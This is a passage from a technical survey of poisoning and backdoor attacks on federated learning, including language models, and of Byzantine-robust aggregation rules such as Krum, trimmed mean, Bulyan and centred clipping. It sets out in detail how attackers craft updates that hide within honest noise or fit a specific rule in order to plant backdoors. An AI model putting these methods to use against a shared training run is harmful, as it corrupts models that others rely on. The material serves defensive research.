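Most of these tests use artificial patches. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) used image-editing software to add natural-looking triggers, such as sunglasses on a face, and trained the malicious model to stay close to the shared one. They report high success rates against trimmed mean, FLAME and two other filters when attackers made up roughly 10 to 20% of participants.

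### Combining a filter with a repair

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Hammer and Anvil* for why these defences keep failing. They describe an attack by one number, δ, the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Filters and limits on influence stop attacks with δ above some value $\delta_1$. Repairs, such as further training on clean data, remove only backdoors with δ below some value $\delta_2$, because erasing a deeply embedded backdoor takes so much retraining that it would damage the model. An attacker who faces only one kind of defence can choose a δ that it doesn't cover. If the coordinator uses both, the attacker needs a δ between $\delta_2$ and $\delta_1$, and none exists if $\delta_2$ is at least as large as $\delta_1$.

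Fenaux and colleagues tested single defences against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence and of every honest update in the round. Twenty participants trained the model, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Attackers needed, out of 20 | Backdoor success (%) | Success with 8 attackers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 1 | 90.5 | 100.0 |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| Further training on clean data | 1 | 87.5 | 98.7 |
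| FLAME | 2 | 55.6 | 98.3 |
| Multi-Metrics (a filter using three distance measures) | 4 | 98.9 | 99.3 |

They designed attacks on 13 defences but tested only seven of the attacks, and argue that the remaining defences have the same weaknesses. FLAME failed even though it combines several methods, because all of its steps target attacks that stand out.

Fenaux and colleagues then added further training on clean data to FLAME, Krum and Multi-Metrics, and report that no attack they tried defeated any of the three combinations. This is the most promising result for defenders so far, but the claim that some pair of defences closes the gap for every δ is a conjecture. The tests included other researchers' attacks, but the team that designed the defence also designed the attacker with full knowledge. The server also needs clean data that resemble the participants' data. The main experiments used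 2,000 images, about 4% of the training set. Such data may be hard to collect when participants' data are private messages on phones, but easier in an open run that trains on public text.

A server with clean data can still fail to stop a backdoor. In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) tested servers that score each participant against a model trained on trusted data. Ten participants, of whom one or two were usually malicious, trained a model to detect network intrusions. For a weak trigger, the best scoring method cut the backdoor's success rate from 40% to 10%. When the trigger was four times as strong, the backdoor succeeded nearly every time, with or without a defence, except on one of the three datasets, where scoring cut success from 99.9% to between 40 and 59%. In a moderate attack, telling the server what the trigger looked like cut success from 49% to 12%. Tusar and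 Sazid argue that earlier defences looked better than they were because their designers had assumed the server would know this.

### From small image models to language models

Model replacement also works on language models. Dao and colleagues tested it on the Reddit task and on ALBERT, a small transformer that classified tweets as positive or negative. With 10% of participants malicious, the backdoor worked more than 95% of the time, and still did 200 rounds after the attackers had left. The server used plain averaging, so these tests don't show whether FLAME or the other filters work on text.

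All the language models in these experiments have fewer than 20 million parameters, and their size may affect how long a backdoor lasts. In the Reddit model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 94% of the weights were in a table with one entry per word. Participants changed only the entries for words in their own data, so the entries for a rare trigger stayed almost as the attacker had left them. In a model like Covenant-72B, such a table is a much smaller share of the weights, and every batch of text changes all the other layers. A backdoor in such a model might therefore fade faster, although a larger model also has more room to store one.

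Malicious updates may also be easier to detect in an open run, because participants who train on portions of the same public text should send more similar updates than phones with different owners do. Gauntlet's equal scaling of updates prevents simple model replacement, but it doesn't stop a participant who trains properly on most of its text, adds a few trigger sentences, and returns every round. In BackFed's image tests, clipping barely slowed that kind of attacker.

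## Byzantine-robust aggregation: rules that limit a minority

Model replacement works because an average gives every participant a fixed weight, and choosing different weights doesn't prevent it. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that if the coordinator combines n updates as $\sum_i \lambda_i x_i$, with any non-zero weights λ, a single participant can make the result equal any vector. The participant subtracts the others' weighted updates from its target vector and divides by its own weight.

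The coordinator does not know who the attacker is, so it cannot set the attacker's weight to zero. A safe rule therefore has to base each update's influence on the updates themselves.

Blanchard and colleagues showed that an obvious rule, picking the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, withstands one attacker but not two. Suppose four honest participants send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. One attacker sends 1,000, and a second sends 200.84, the average of the other five. The coordinator picks 200.84, because the average of a set of numbers is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them.

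### Measuring robustness

Robust aggregation means combining updates by a rule that a bounded minority of arbitrary updates can't pull far from the honest average. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, turned this into an exact condition. Let f be the largest number of Byzantine participants that the coordinator expects among n. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any updates $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and every group S of n − f of them,

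$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S\rVert^2$$

Here $\bar{x}_S$ is the group's average. The left side is the squared error of the result, and the right side is κ times the group's variance, so a smaller κ gives a tighter bound on the error. The condition covers every group of that size because the coordinator doesn't know which one is honest. If all the honest updates are identical, their variance is zero and the rule must return exactly that update, whatever the attackers send.

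If five participants send the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 50, and only the last is malicious, the honest updates have an average of 1.05 and a variance of 0.0125. The mean of all five is 10.84, and its squared error from the honest average is about 7,700 times the honest variance. The attacker can increase this ratio without limit, so no finite κ exists for the mean. A rule that returned 1.1 would have a squared error of only 0.2 times the variance.

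### Why half is the limit

No aggregation rule that uses only the updates can withstand attackers who make up half of the participants. Suppose three participants send 0 and three send 1. A robust rule must return 0 if the first three are honest and 1 if the other three are. The coordinator receives the same six numbers in both cases, so any answer is wrong in at least one of them. The attackers can make the possible error as large as they like by sending, for example, a million instead of 1. Observing more rounds doesn't help, because the attackers can behave consistently in every round.

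A similar argument shows that even a small minority causes some unavoidable error. Suppose four participants send 0, one sends 1, and at most one is malicious. The rule must return 0, since the four identical updates may be the honest ones. But the honest group may instead be three zeros and the 1. Its average is then 0.25 and its variance 0.1875, so the squared error of 0.0625 is a third of the variance. Allouah and colleagues proved the general result:

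$$\kappa \ge \frac{f}{n-2f}$$

With 20 participants, this minimum rises from 0.06 for one attacker to 4.5 for nine, and at ten no robust rule exists.

### Median and trimmed mean

The simplest robust rules treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median sorts the n values that participants sent for a parameter and takes the middle one. The trimmed mean discards the f largest and f smallest values and averages the rest:

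$$F_k = \frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{j=f+1}^{n-f} x_{(j),k}$$

where $x_{(j),k}$ is the j-th smallest value for parameter k. In the example with five updates, the median is 1.1. Trimming once leaves 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and their mean is also 1.1.

Trimming works because any malicious value that survives has at least f values above it and f below. At most f − 1 values on each side can come from other attackers, so the surviving value lies between two honest ones. Attackers can still shift the result. González and colleagues give an example in which honest participants send 1, 4 and 7 for one parameter and the attacker sends −4, the honest average with its sign flipped. Trimming removes −4 and 7, so the mean is 2.5 instead of 4.

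Aggregating each parameter separately can also discard information from honest participants. If three honest participants send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the average is one third for every parameter, but the median is zero, so the model doesn't change. In the Reddit model's word table, the median would discard updates to any word that fewer than half of the participants use.

### Geometric median

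The geometric median treats each update as a single point and looks for the position with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$F = \arg\min_{y} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert y - x_i\rVert$$

The ordinary average minimises the sum of squared distances to the updates, so an update pulls harder the further away it is. The geometric median minimises the sum of plain distances, so every update pulls equally hard and an attacker gains nothing by moving from 50 to 5,000. For a single parameter, it is the ordinary median, 1.1 in the example. For the three updates that each change a different parameter, it gives one third for each parameter, as the average does. No general formula gives the exact point, so the coordinator has to approximate it in repeated steps.

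### Krum and Multi-Krum

Blanchard and colleagues repaired the distance rule that two colluding attackers can defeat. They named the result Krum, after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire. The coordinator measures the squared distance between every pair of updates. It then gives each update a score, the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2$$

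where N(i) is the set of those neighbours. The coordinator keeps the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. Very remote updates no longer matter, because they are nobody's near neighbours.

With five updates and f = 1, each score uses two neighbours. The updates 1.0 and 1.1 each score 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, 0.9 and 1.2 each score 0.05, and 50 scores about 4,773. Krum therefore picks 1.0 or 1.1, and the original rule breaks the tie by choosing the participant with the lower identifier.

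Krum requires 2f + 2 < n so that accomplices can't supply all the neighbours in an attacker's score. If the coordinator sets f = 2 with five participants, which breaks this requirement, each score uses only one neighbour. Two attackers who both send 50 then score zero because their values are identical, and Krum picks 50. Later versions count one more neighbour, so they work whenever f is below n/2.

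Comparing every pair of updates takes a lot of computation. Twenty participants make 190 pairs, while 5,000 phones make about 12.5 million, and each comparison covers every parameter. Krum also discards most of the honest updates because it keeps only one, including that participant's random error. Multi-Krum instead averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = 4 in the example, it returns 1.05, which is the average of the honest updates.

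*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) cites several comparisons in which Multi-Krum was more robust than Krum and made training faster. It presents its bounds on Multi-Krum's κ as the first proof that the rule is robust, although *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already proved a related property for a slightly adapted version.

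### Bulyan

Distance-based rules have a weakness in large models. If honest updates typically deviate by σ in each of d parameters, their overall distance from the average is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. An attacker can copy the average in every parameter but one and shift that one by $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. With a million parameters, that shift is 1,000σ, yet the update's overall distance looks normal. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) describes an attack that uses this leeway and introduces Bulyan, a rule designed to reduce it, with a proof that the remaining leeway shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$.

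Bulyan combines selection by distance with a check of each parameter. As *FedGraM* (2025) describes it, the coordinator runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly, each time moving the chosen update into a shortlist, until the list holds θ = n − 2f updates. For every parameter, it then finds the median of the shortlisted values and averages the β = θ − 2f values closest to it:

$$F_k = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{x \in M_k} x$$

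where $M_k$ is the set of those closest values. An attacker who hides a huge value in one parameter may reach the shortlist, but the value won't be near the median. Descriptions of the rule vary. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) shortlists n − 2f − 2 updates, which leaves at least 2f + 3 for the last run of Krum, the fewest it can handle.

Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3, so it takes seven participants to withstand one attacker, more than the five in the example. When n = 4f + 3, the version in *FedGraM* averages only three values per parameter, which leaves much of the honest participants' random error in the result. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that participants must compensate by computing their gradients on larger batches.

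### Centred clipping

The norm clipping described earlier limits an update's distance from zero, that is, from no change to the model. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, limit its distance from a running estimate v of the honest average instead. Their rule, centred clipping, repeats

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v\rVert}\right)$$

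where τ is the largest distance that counts in full. By default, v starts at the previous round's result, and the next section deals with what past updates add to a defence.

Suppose v starts at 1.0 and τ is 0.5. The five updates differ from v by −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 49, and clipping reduces the 49 to 0.5. The average of the clipped differences is 0.14, so v becomes 1.14. Repeating the process brings v to 1.175. This is a little above the honest average of 1.05 because the attacker's update still contributes a difference of 0.5 each time. A smaller τ would reduce the attacker's influence but would also start to clip honest updates.

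The computation grows only in proportion to the number of participants, and Karimireddy and colleagues found that one repetition per round was often enough. Their proof applies only when at most 10% of participants are attackers. If δ is the attackers' share and ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest updates, the expected squared error after many repetitions is at most 4000δρ². With 10% attackers, this bound is 400ρ², which is too loose to be reassuring by itself. They say they didn't try to optimise the constants.

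### Comparing the guarantees

The table lists κ for 20 participants, using the smallest values that Allouah and colleagues proved for the median, geometric median and trimmed mean, and that Bareilles and colleagues proved for Krum and Multi-Krum. Computation is listed per parameter.

| Rule | Cost grows with | Attackers allowed | κ at most, 2 attackers | κ at most, 8 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
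| Median | n | under half | 5.1 | 36 |
| Trimmed mean | n log n | under half | 0.84 | 36 |
| Geometric median (approximate) | n | under half | 5.1 | 36 |
| Krum (later version) | n² | under half | 6.6 | 17.5 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | n² | under half | 2.6 | 17.3 |
| Bulyan | n² | under a quarter | – | – |
| Centred clipping | n | up to 10% (proved) | – | – |
| Minimum for any rule | | | 0.125 | 2 |

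These are upper limits, and a rule's true κ may be much lower. Bareilles and colleagues also proved lower limits. With two attackers, these are 1.0 for Krum and 0.5 for Multi-Krum, so the trimmed mean is provably better than Krum in the worst case, but the bounds don't show whether it is better than Multi-Krum. With eight attackers, Krum and Multi-Krum have the stronger guarantees.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

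A small κ limits the error in one round. Training takes many rounds, and Allouah and colleagues proved what follows when the coordinator applies an (f, κ)-robust rule to every step of gradient descent. After T steps, the best model $\hat\theta$ along the way (the one with the shortest combined update) satisfies

$$\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\hat\theta)\rVert^2 \;\le\; 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,(\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_0) - \mathcal{L}^*)}{T}$$

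Here $\mathcal{L}_H$ is the average loss of the honest participants, $\mathcal{L}^*$ is its lowest possible value, and L limits how quickly the gradient can change. G measures heterogeneity. At any point in training, the mean squared distance of the honest gradients from their average is at most G². The theorem guarantees that training reaches a region where the honest loss is nearly flat. The term with T vanishes as training continues, but 4κG² doesn't. With two attackers among 20 participants, the trimmed mean may leave a gradient of length 1.8G, and the median may leave one of length 4.5G.

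If honest participants have the same data and compute exact gradients, G is zero and the attackers can't prevent convergence. Otherwise, no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below the order of (f/n)G². Allouah and colleagues reach this order with nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours (including itself) before applying a robust rule. Mixing changes the rule's guarantee from κ to at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f). With one attacker among 100 participants, the median's guarantee improves from 4.1 to 0.41, but with two among 20 it worsens slightly, from 5.1 to 5.4.

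Participants estimate gradients from small batches, which adds random noise. Blanchard and colleagues' proof that Krum's result points in roughly the right direction holds only if the true gradient is long enough compared with this noise. With two attackers among 20 participants, the gradient must be at least about 7.1 times as long as the typical error of an honest update. Gradients shrink as training approaches a minimum, so the guarantee eventually stops applying. Larger batches postpone this, but halving the error takes four times as many examples.

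Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, studied the median and trimmed mean when every participant draws its examples from the same source. If each of n participants holds N examples and a share α is malicious, the error in the weights that the trimmed mean finds is of the order

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}$$

They proved that when the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum, no method can do better, except by constant or logarithmic factors or in how the error depends on the number of parameters. With 100 participants, 10,000 examples each and 10% attackers, both parts of the error equal 0.001. Recruiting more participants shrinks only the second part, which is ordinary sampling error. The median adds a further error of order 1/N.

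These results also require noise that isn't too lopsided or prone to extreme values. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example of a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of 1.26. Even with unlimited participants and no attackers, a coordinator that uses the median would get an update 16% too small. They warn that language data often produce noise with many extreme values. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that if only the noise's variance in each direction is bounded, the error of both rules grows with $\sqrt{d}$, where d is the number of parameters. The κ values in the table don't contain d, but they multiply a variance that is summed over all parameters.

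Finally, the coordinator needs a reliable upper limit, f, on the number of attackers. If two of five participants send 50 and the others send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, trimming one value from each end leaves 1.0, 1.1 and 50, whose mean is 17.4. The median doesn't use f and still returns 1.1, but it also fails once attackers make up half of the participants. Setting f too high discards honest updates. The limit has to hold in each round, and it applies to updates, so one party with several identities counts several times.

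Even when all these assumptions hold, the theorems describe only the honest participants' average loss, so they don't rule out backdoors.

### Adding a small trusted dataset

The one-half limit applies when the coordinator has only the updates. With three zeros and three ones, a rough estimate of the right answer from any trustworthy source would be enough to decide which group to believe. *FLTrust* (2020) gets this estimate from a small, clean "root" dataset that the coordinator collects itself.

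In each round, the coordinator trains the shared model on the root data and obtains its own update $x_0$. It scores each participant by the angle between the two updates, $t_i = \max(0, \cos(x_i, x_0))$. An update in the same direction scores 1, one at 60 degrees scores 0.5, and one at 90 degrees or more scores 0. The coordinator then rescales every update to the length of $x_0$ and takes a weighted average:

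$$F = \frac{1}{\sum_i t_i}\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i\,\frac{\lVert x_0\rVert}{\lVert x_i\rVert}\,x_i$$

Suppose four of five participants send −50, the fifth sends 1.1, and the root data give 1.0. The median is −50. *FLTrust* gives the four attackers a score of zero, rescales the remaining update and returns 1.0. The paper tests the method on six datasets with a large fraction of malicious participants, and includes attacks adapted to the defence. It reports models as good as those that plain averaging produces without an attack.

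This method requires the coordinator to collect and check clean data, train on them every round, and see each participant's update. It also replaces trust in a majority with trust in the root data. In the earlier example with three honest participants, A, B and C sent pseudo-gradients of 6, 3 and −3, and the average moved the shared weight from 10 to 8. If the root data resembled A's, the coordinator's own update would be 6. C would score zero, B's update would be scaled up to 6, and the weight would move to 4, where A's data alone would take it. The root data therefore have to represent all the participants. An attacker whose update points in roughly the right direction also keeps some influence, and Tusar and Sazid found in tests that scoring against trusted data often fails to stop a strong backdoor.

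## Where robust aggregation stops working

A robust rule guarantees that each round's error stays below some multiple of the variation among honest updates. Honest updates always vary, because participants compute them on small batches and often on different kinds of data. An attacker whose updates stay within that variation can ruin the model without violating the guarantee.

### Hiding within the noise

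Early work on robust aggregation assumed that an attacker has to send something extreme. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that a shift about as large as ordinary noise is sufficient. For every parameter, the attacker works out the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest values, and all its accomplices send

$$\mu + z\sigma$$

The attacker wants z as large as possible, but small enough that some honest values lie even further out. Suppose 24 of 50 participants are malicious. If two honest participants happen to send values beyond μ + zσ, then 26 of the 50 values are at or beyond that point, and the median is the attacker's number. Baruch and colleagues chose z = 1.75, which 4% of normally distributed values exceed. (With 26 honest participants, that is only about one value. A z of about 1.4 would give the two that the attacker needs.)

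The same update defeats Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbours. With d parameters, two honest updates are typically a squared distance of 2σ²d apart, while the malicious update is (1 + z²)σ²d from an honest one. At z = 1 the two distances are equal, and identical copies sent by accomplices are at distance zero from each other. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which rule the coordinator uses. If all participants draw their data from the same source, it also doesn't need to see anyone else's update, because it can estimate μ and σ by training honestly on its own machines first.

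Baruch and colleagues tested the attack with 51 participants on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Their network reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. The table shows results with about 20% of participants malicious and z set to 1.

| Rule | Relative loss of accuracy | Accuracy left, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean (a variant that keeps the values nearest the median) | 45% | 33% |
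| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

Plain averaging did best because it dilutes the shift. If 24% of participants move by 1.5σ, the average moves by only 0.36σ. Krum may select a malicious update and apply it undiluted, and the model trained with it lost a third of its accuracy when 5% of participants were malicious. The coordinator can't safely go back to averaging, because a single huge update would then wreck the model, and Baruch and colleagues point out that an attacker could assign one accomplice to send it.

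A shift of one standard deviation (σ) can be much larger than the average gradient that the coordinator is trying to find, because a single participant's gradient is mostly noise. When Baruch and colleagues shifted every participant's parameters by 0.5σ, accuracy on the photographs fell from 59.6% to 28.4%. On handwritten digits, an easier task on which participants agree more, it fell only from 96.1% to 89.0%.

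### The wrong direction at a permitted distance

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, attacked a different weakness in the theorems. Most of them guarantee that the combined update is close to the honest average. Training only makes progress if it also points in roughly the same direction, which means that its inner product with the true gradient must not be negative:

$$\langle \nabla F,\; \text{combined update}\rangle \ge 0$$

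Suppose three honest participants send updates of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which is an honest participant's value and only 0.2 from the honest mean. But its sign is opposite to that of the honest mean, so it moves the model the wrong way.

An attack on Krum has to be subtler. In another example from Xie and colleagues, six honest participants send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers all send −0.1. Krum scores each update by adding up its squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, then picks the update with the lowest score. The nearest neighbours of an attacker's update are the other two attackers' updates, at distance zero, and the honest 0 and 0.02, so its score is 0.0244. The best honest score is 0.0304, so Krum picks −0.1, although the honest mean is 0.217.

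The attack gets easier as training proceeds, because the true gradient shrinks while the noise remains. If 12 of 25 participants are malicious, they can make the median equal the smallest of the 13 honest values. On average, that value is at least 0.29 standard deviations below the honest mean for any noise distribution, and about 1.7 below it for normal noise. Once the true gradient is smaller than this difference, the median points in the wrong direction on average. Blanchard and colleagues' proof for Krum doesn't cover this case either, because it requires the gradient to be large compared with the noise.

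Xie and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10 with 25 participants, where the attackers sent the honest average multiplied by −ε. The median failed when ε was large. Krum failed when ε was small, including at 0.1, but withstood ε = 10. They explain that Blanchard and colleagues had tested Krum against a similar attack only with a very long vector, which Krum rejects. Xie and colleagues used 12 attackers against the median and 11 against Krum, the most that each rule permits. The results of Baruch and colleagues are more worrying in practice because attackers made up only 20% of participants or fewer.

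### Small biases add up

A single round of either attack does little damage. The damage comes from repeating it, because random errors partly cancel and a constant bias doesn't. If each step has random noise with standard deviation σ and the attackers add a bias b, then after T steps the two have moved the model by about

$$\sigma\sqrt{T} \quad\text{and}\quad bT$$

With σ = 1 and b = 0.1, the bias is a tenth of the noise in any one step. After 100 steps, each has moved the model by about 10. After 10,000 steps, the noise has moved it by about 100 and the bias by 1,000.

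Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no rule can prevent this if it treats each round's updates as an anonymous pile. For some problems with a single bowl-shaped minimum, and with enough participants, the loss stays above the best possible value by at least the order of

$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

however long training continues. Here δ is the attackers' share and μ now stands for how steeply the bowl curves. The result covers the median, geometric median, trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. It also covers centred clipping if participants send fresh gradients, because remembering last round's combined result doesn't reveal who sent what.

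The remedy is to follow each participant over time. Instead of its latest gradient $g_t$, each participant sends its momentum, a running average of all its gradients:

$$m_t = (1-\beta)\,g_t + \beta\, m_{t-1}$$

With β = 0.99, this averages roughly the last 100 gradients. If the true gradient changes slowly, the standard deviation of the noise in an honest participant's message falls from 1 to about 0.07. A bias of 0.1 in every step is still 0.1 after averaging, so its size relative to the noise rises from 0.1 to 1.4. To stay as well hidden as before, the attacker would have to make the bias about 14 times smaller.

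Old gradients become misleading if the model moves quickly, so the coordinator has to combine heavier momentum with a lower learning rate. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, with a suitable rule and settings, the average squared gradient over T steps then falls in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\delta\right)}$$

This eventually reaches zero, so attackers can delay training but not stop it. The delay may be long. With 25 participants and 20% attackers, the term in brackets rises from 0.04 to 0.24, so reaching the same bound takes about six times as many steps, even ignoring the large constants in the proof.

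In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 participants, momentum generally helped every rule against both attacks. Centred clipping did best and came close to the results of training without attackers, but both attacks predated the defence. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) redesigned them to get past centred clipping with momentum. Centred clipping limits how far an update can be from the previous combined momentum. The server broadcasts that momentum to everyone, so attackers know the reference point and can place their updates accordingly.

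Momentum also requires the same participants to return under the same identities. If different participants can be malicious in each round, the lower bound applies to every method, including those with memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance. That is reasonable for hospitals, but a phone that joins a training task once has no history to average. In an open run where identities are easy to replace, an attacker can discard its history by taking a new identity.

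### When honest participants disagree

Using more data or averaging over a longer period reduces noise, but not lasting differences between participants. Suppose ten hospitals train a model. For one parameter, nine send 0 and the tenth, which treats patients with a rare disease, sends 10. At most one of the ten is malicious, but as in the earlier example with four zeros and a one, the coordinator can't tell which one, if any. The honest average is 0 if the tenth hospital is the attacker and about 1.1 if one of the others is. The coordinator can minimize its worst-case error by returning the midpoint, about 0.56, but it will be off by about 0.56 in either case. The median returns 0, so the model never learns about the rare disease.

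An attacker can imitate a rare honest participant by sending exactly what that participant would send. This is why the unavoidable squared gradient of order (f/n)G² from the previous section grows with G, the measure of heterogeneity.

Robust aggregation rules can fail even without attackers. If 51 participants hold +1 and 50 hold −1, the mean is almost 0, but the median, geometric median and Krum all return 1. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) showed the same effect in training. Twenty honest participants learned to recognise handwritten digits from a dataset in which each digit was rarer than the one before. In a separate test with 25 participants and balanced data, five attackers copied one honest participant. Inspecting updates can't filter out this mimic attack, because an honest participant computed each copied update.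 The table gives the percentage accuracy.

| Rule | No attackers, similar data | No attackers, different data | Mimic attack, similar data | Mimic attack, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 37.3 |
| Median | 97.7 | 80.4 | 90.8 | 64.3 |
| Geometric median | 98.6 | 82.6 | 92.9 | 78.9 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

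Without attackers, models trained with the three rules designed to find a typical update learned to recognize only the two or three most common digits. Larger batches don't help when participants have different kinds of data. The model trained with centred clipping stayed accurate because this rule shortens unusual updates instead of discarding them.

### Mixing updates before combining them

Two methods make honest updates more alike before a robust rule combines them. Bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed in the same paper, shuffles the updates, divides them into groups of s, and averages each group. The robust rule is then applied to the group averages. In the example with +1 and −1, each pair averages to −1, 0 or 1, and the median of these averages is usually 0.

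Averaging inputs in groups of s, known as bucketing, divides their variance by s. But one attacker can spoil a whole group's average, so the share of bad inputs can also grow s-fold. With 20 participants, two of them attackers, pairs give ten inputs and groups of four give five, and in both cases two inputs may be bad. Groups of five give only four inputs, and no rule can handle two bad inputs out of four. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, with a suitable s, bucketing reduces the expected error of Krum and the geometric median to the lowest possible order, provided that attackers make up less than a quarter of participants for Krum and less than half for the geometric median.

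Allouah and colleagues object that this guarantee holds only on average over the random shuffles, and that an unlucky shuffle can give a much worse result. Their nearest-neighbour mixing, described in the previous section, uses no randomness. Suppose six of eleven participants send +1, five send −1, and the coordinator allows for two attackers, so each update is replaced by the average of the nine nearest to it. For a participant that sent +1, those are the six +1s and three −1s, which average 0.33. For a participant that sent −1, they are the five −1s and four +1s, which average −0.11. The median of the mixed values is 0.33, which is closer to the true mean of 0.09 than the unmixed median of 1.

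Mixing removes most of the error that comes from picking one side, but it can't distinguish the hospital with rare patients from an attacker. Allouah and colleagues report that mixing clearly outperformed earlier methods on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. González and colleagues found less encouraging results when data differed as much as possible. They tested the trimmed mean with both clipping and mixing on ten honest participants and two attackers. The combination did well against a tuned version of the Little Is Enough attack but did worse against two others.

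Heterogeneity matters less if one model can fit everyone's data. All honest participants' gradients then shrink to zero together, and Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training with bucketing and momentum can then reach the exact optimum despite attackers. An image classifier with far more parameters than examples can come close to fitting all the data. A language model can't predict two different endings of the same sentence with certainty, so some disagreement between honest gradients remains.

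### Attacks designed for a particular rule

Coordinators often publish their aggregation rule, and attackers can then optimise against it. The simplest method is to tune an existing attack. González and colleagues' software library tries a range of sizes for the Little Is Enough and inner-product attacks and keeps the size that moves the combined update furthest from the honest mean. Since a rule can withstand one attack and fail under another, the library reports the rule's accuracy under the most damaging attack tested. This measure is still lenient, because it uses the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training.

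In 2020, Fang and colleagues designed attacks against specific aggregation rules such as Krum, using knowledge of the other participants' updates. In 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr introduced attacks that push the malicious update as far as possible in a harmful direction while limiting its distance from the honest ones. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Bypassing Krum*, sought an attack that doesn't require access to anyone else's update.

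Their attacker trains six clean models on its own data, varying the learning rate and number of passes, and uses the resulting updates as stand-ins for those of honest participants. It then trains a model with a backdoor and trains it further to reduce a Krum-like score, the average squared distance from its update to the nearest stand-ins, while keeping the backdoor and a normal update length. If the update is still too far from the most central stand-in, the attacker moves it part of the way there.

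Subramanian and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, ten per round, three of them malicious. The table shows how often the model gave triggered images the attacker's label at the end of training, with accuracy on clean images in brackets. The "constrained" attack, from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, limits an update's size and direction.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Krum | Multi-Krum |
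|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled update | 98.5% (92.2%) | 7.9% (84.0%) | 5.4% (94.4%) |
| Constrained update | 100% (92.7%) | 76.0% (71.3%) | 99.5% (93.0%) |
| Update fitted to Krum | 95.6% (94.4%) | 100% (91.8%) | 99.7% (93.1%) |

Krum selected a malicious update in 29 rounds under the new attack, up from 9. Multi-Krum accepted 175 of 300 malicious updates, up from 62. Even with one attacker per round, the backdoor's final success rate under Krum reached 98.2%. The attack also reached 97.7% against the trimmed mean, although Subramanian and colleagues hadn't designed it for that defense.

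The advantage over the older constrained attack is smaller than it appears from the final figures. The older attack had already defeated Multi-Krum, and its success rate against Krum averaged 92.2% once it had taken hold, though it varied a lot between rounds. The network also had only about 270,000 parameters. Still, the result shows that keeping other participants' updates secret wouldn't protect Krum from an attacker with representative data. The attack would be harder if the attacker's data differed greatly from everyone else's, because its stand-ins for their updates would be poor. It would also be harder if honest updates were nearly identical, because even a small deviation would stand out.

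### Are large models impossible to secure?

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, argue that these problems rule out models that are both highly accurate and secure. Part of their argument concerns privacy. The part about malicious participants starts from a theorem. Suppose f of N users are malicious, and every user's vector lies within a distance Δ of zero. Then no method can guarantee an error smaller than

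$$\frac{f}{N-f}\,\Delta$$

The proof generalizes the hospital example. If N − f users send −Δ and f send +Δ in some direction, the minority may be either attackers or honest users with unusual data. The honest averages in these two cases differ by 2fΔ/(N − f), so any answer is wrong by at least fΔ/(N − f) in one of them.

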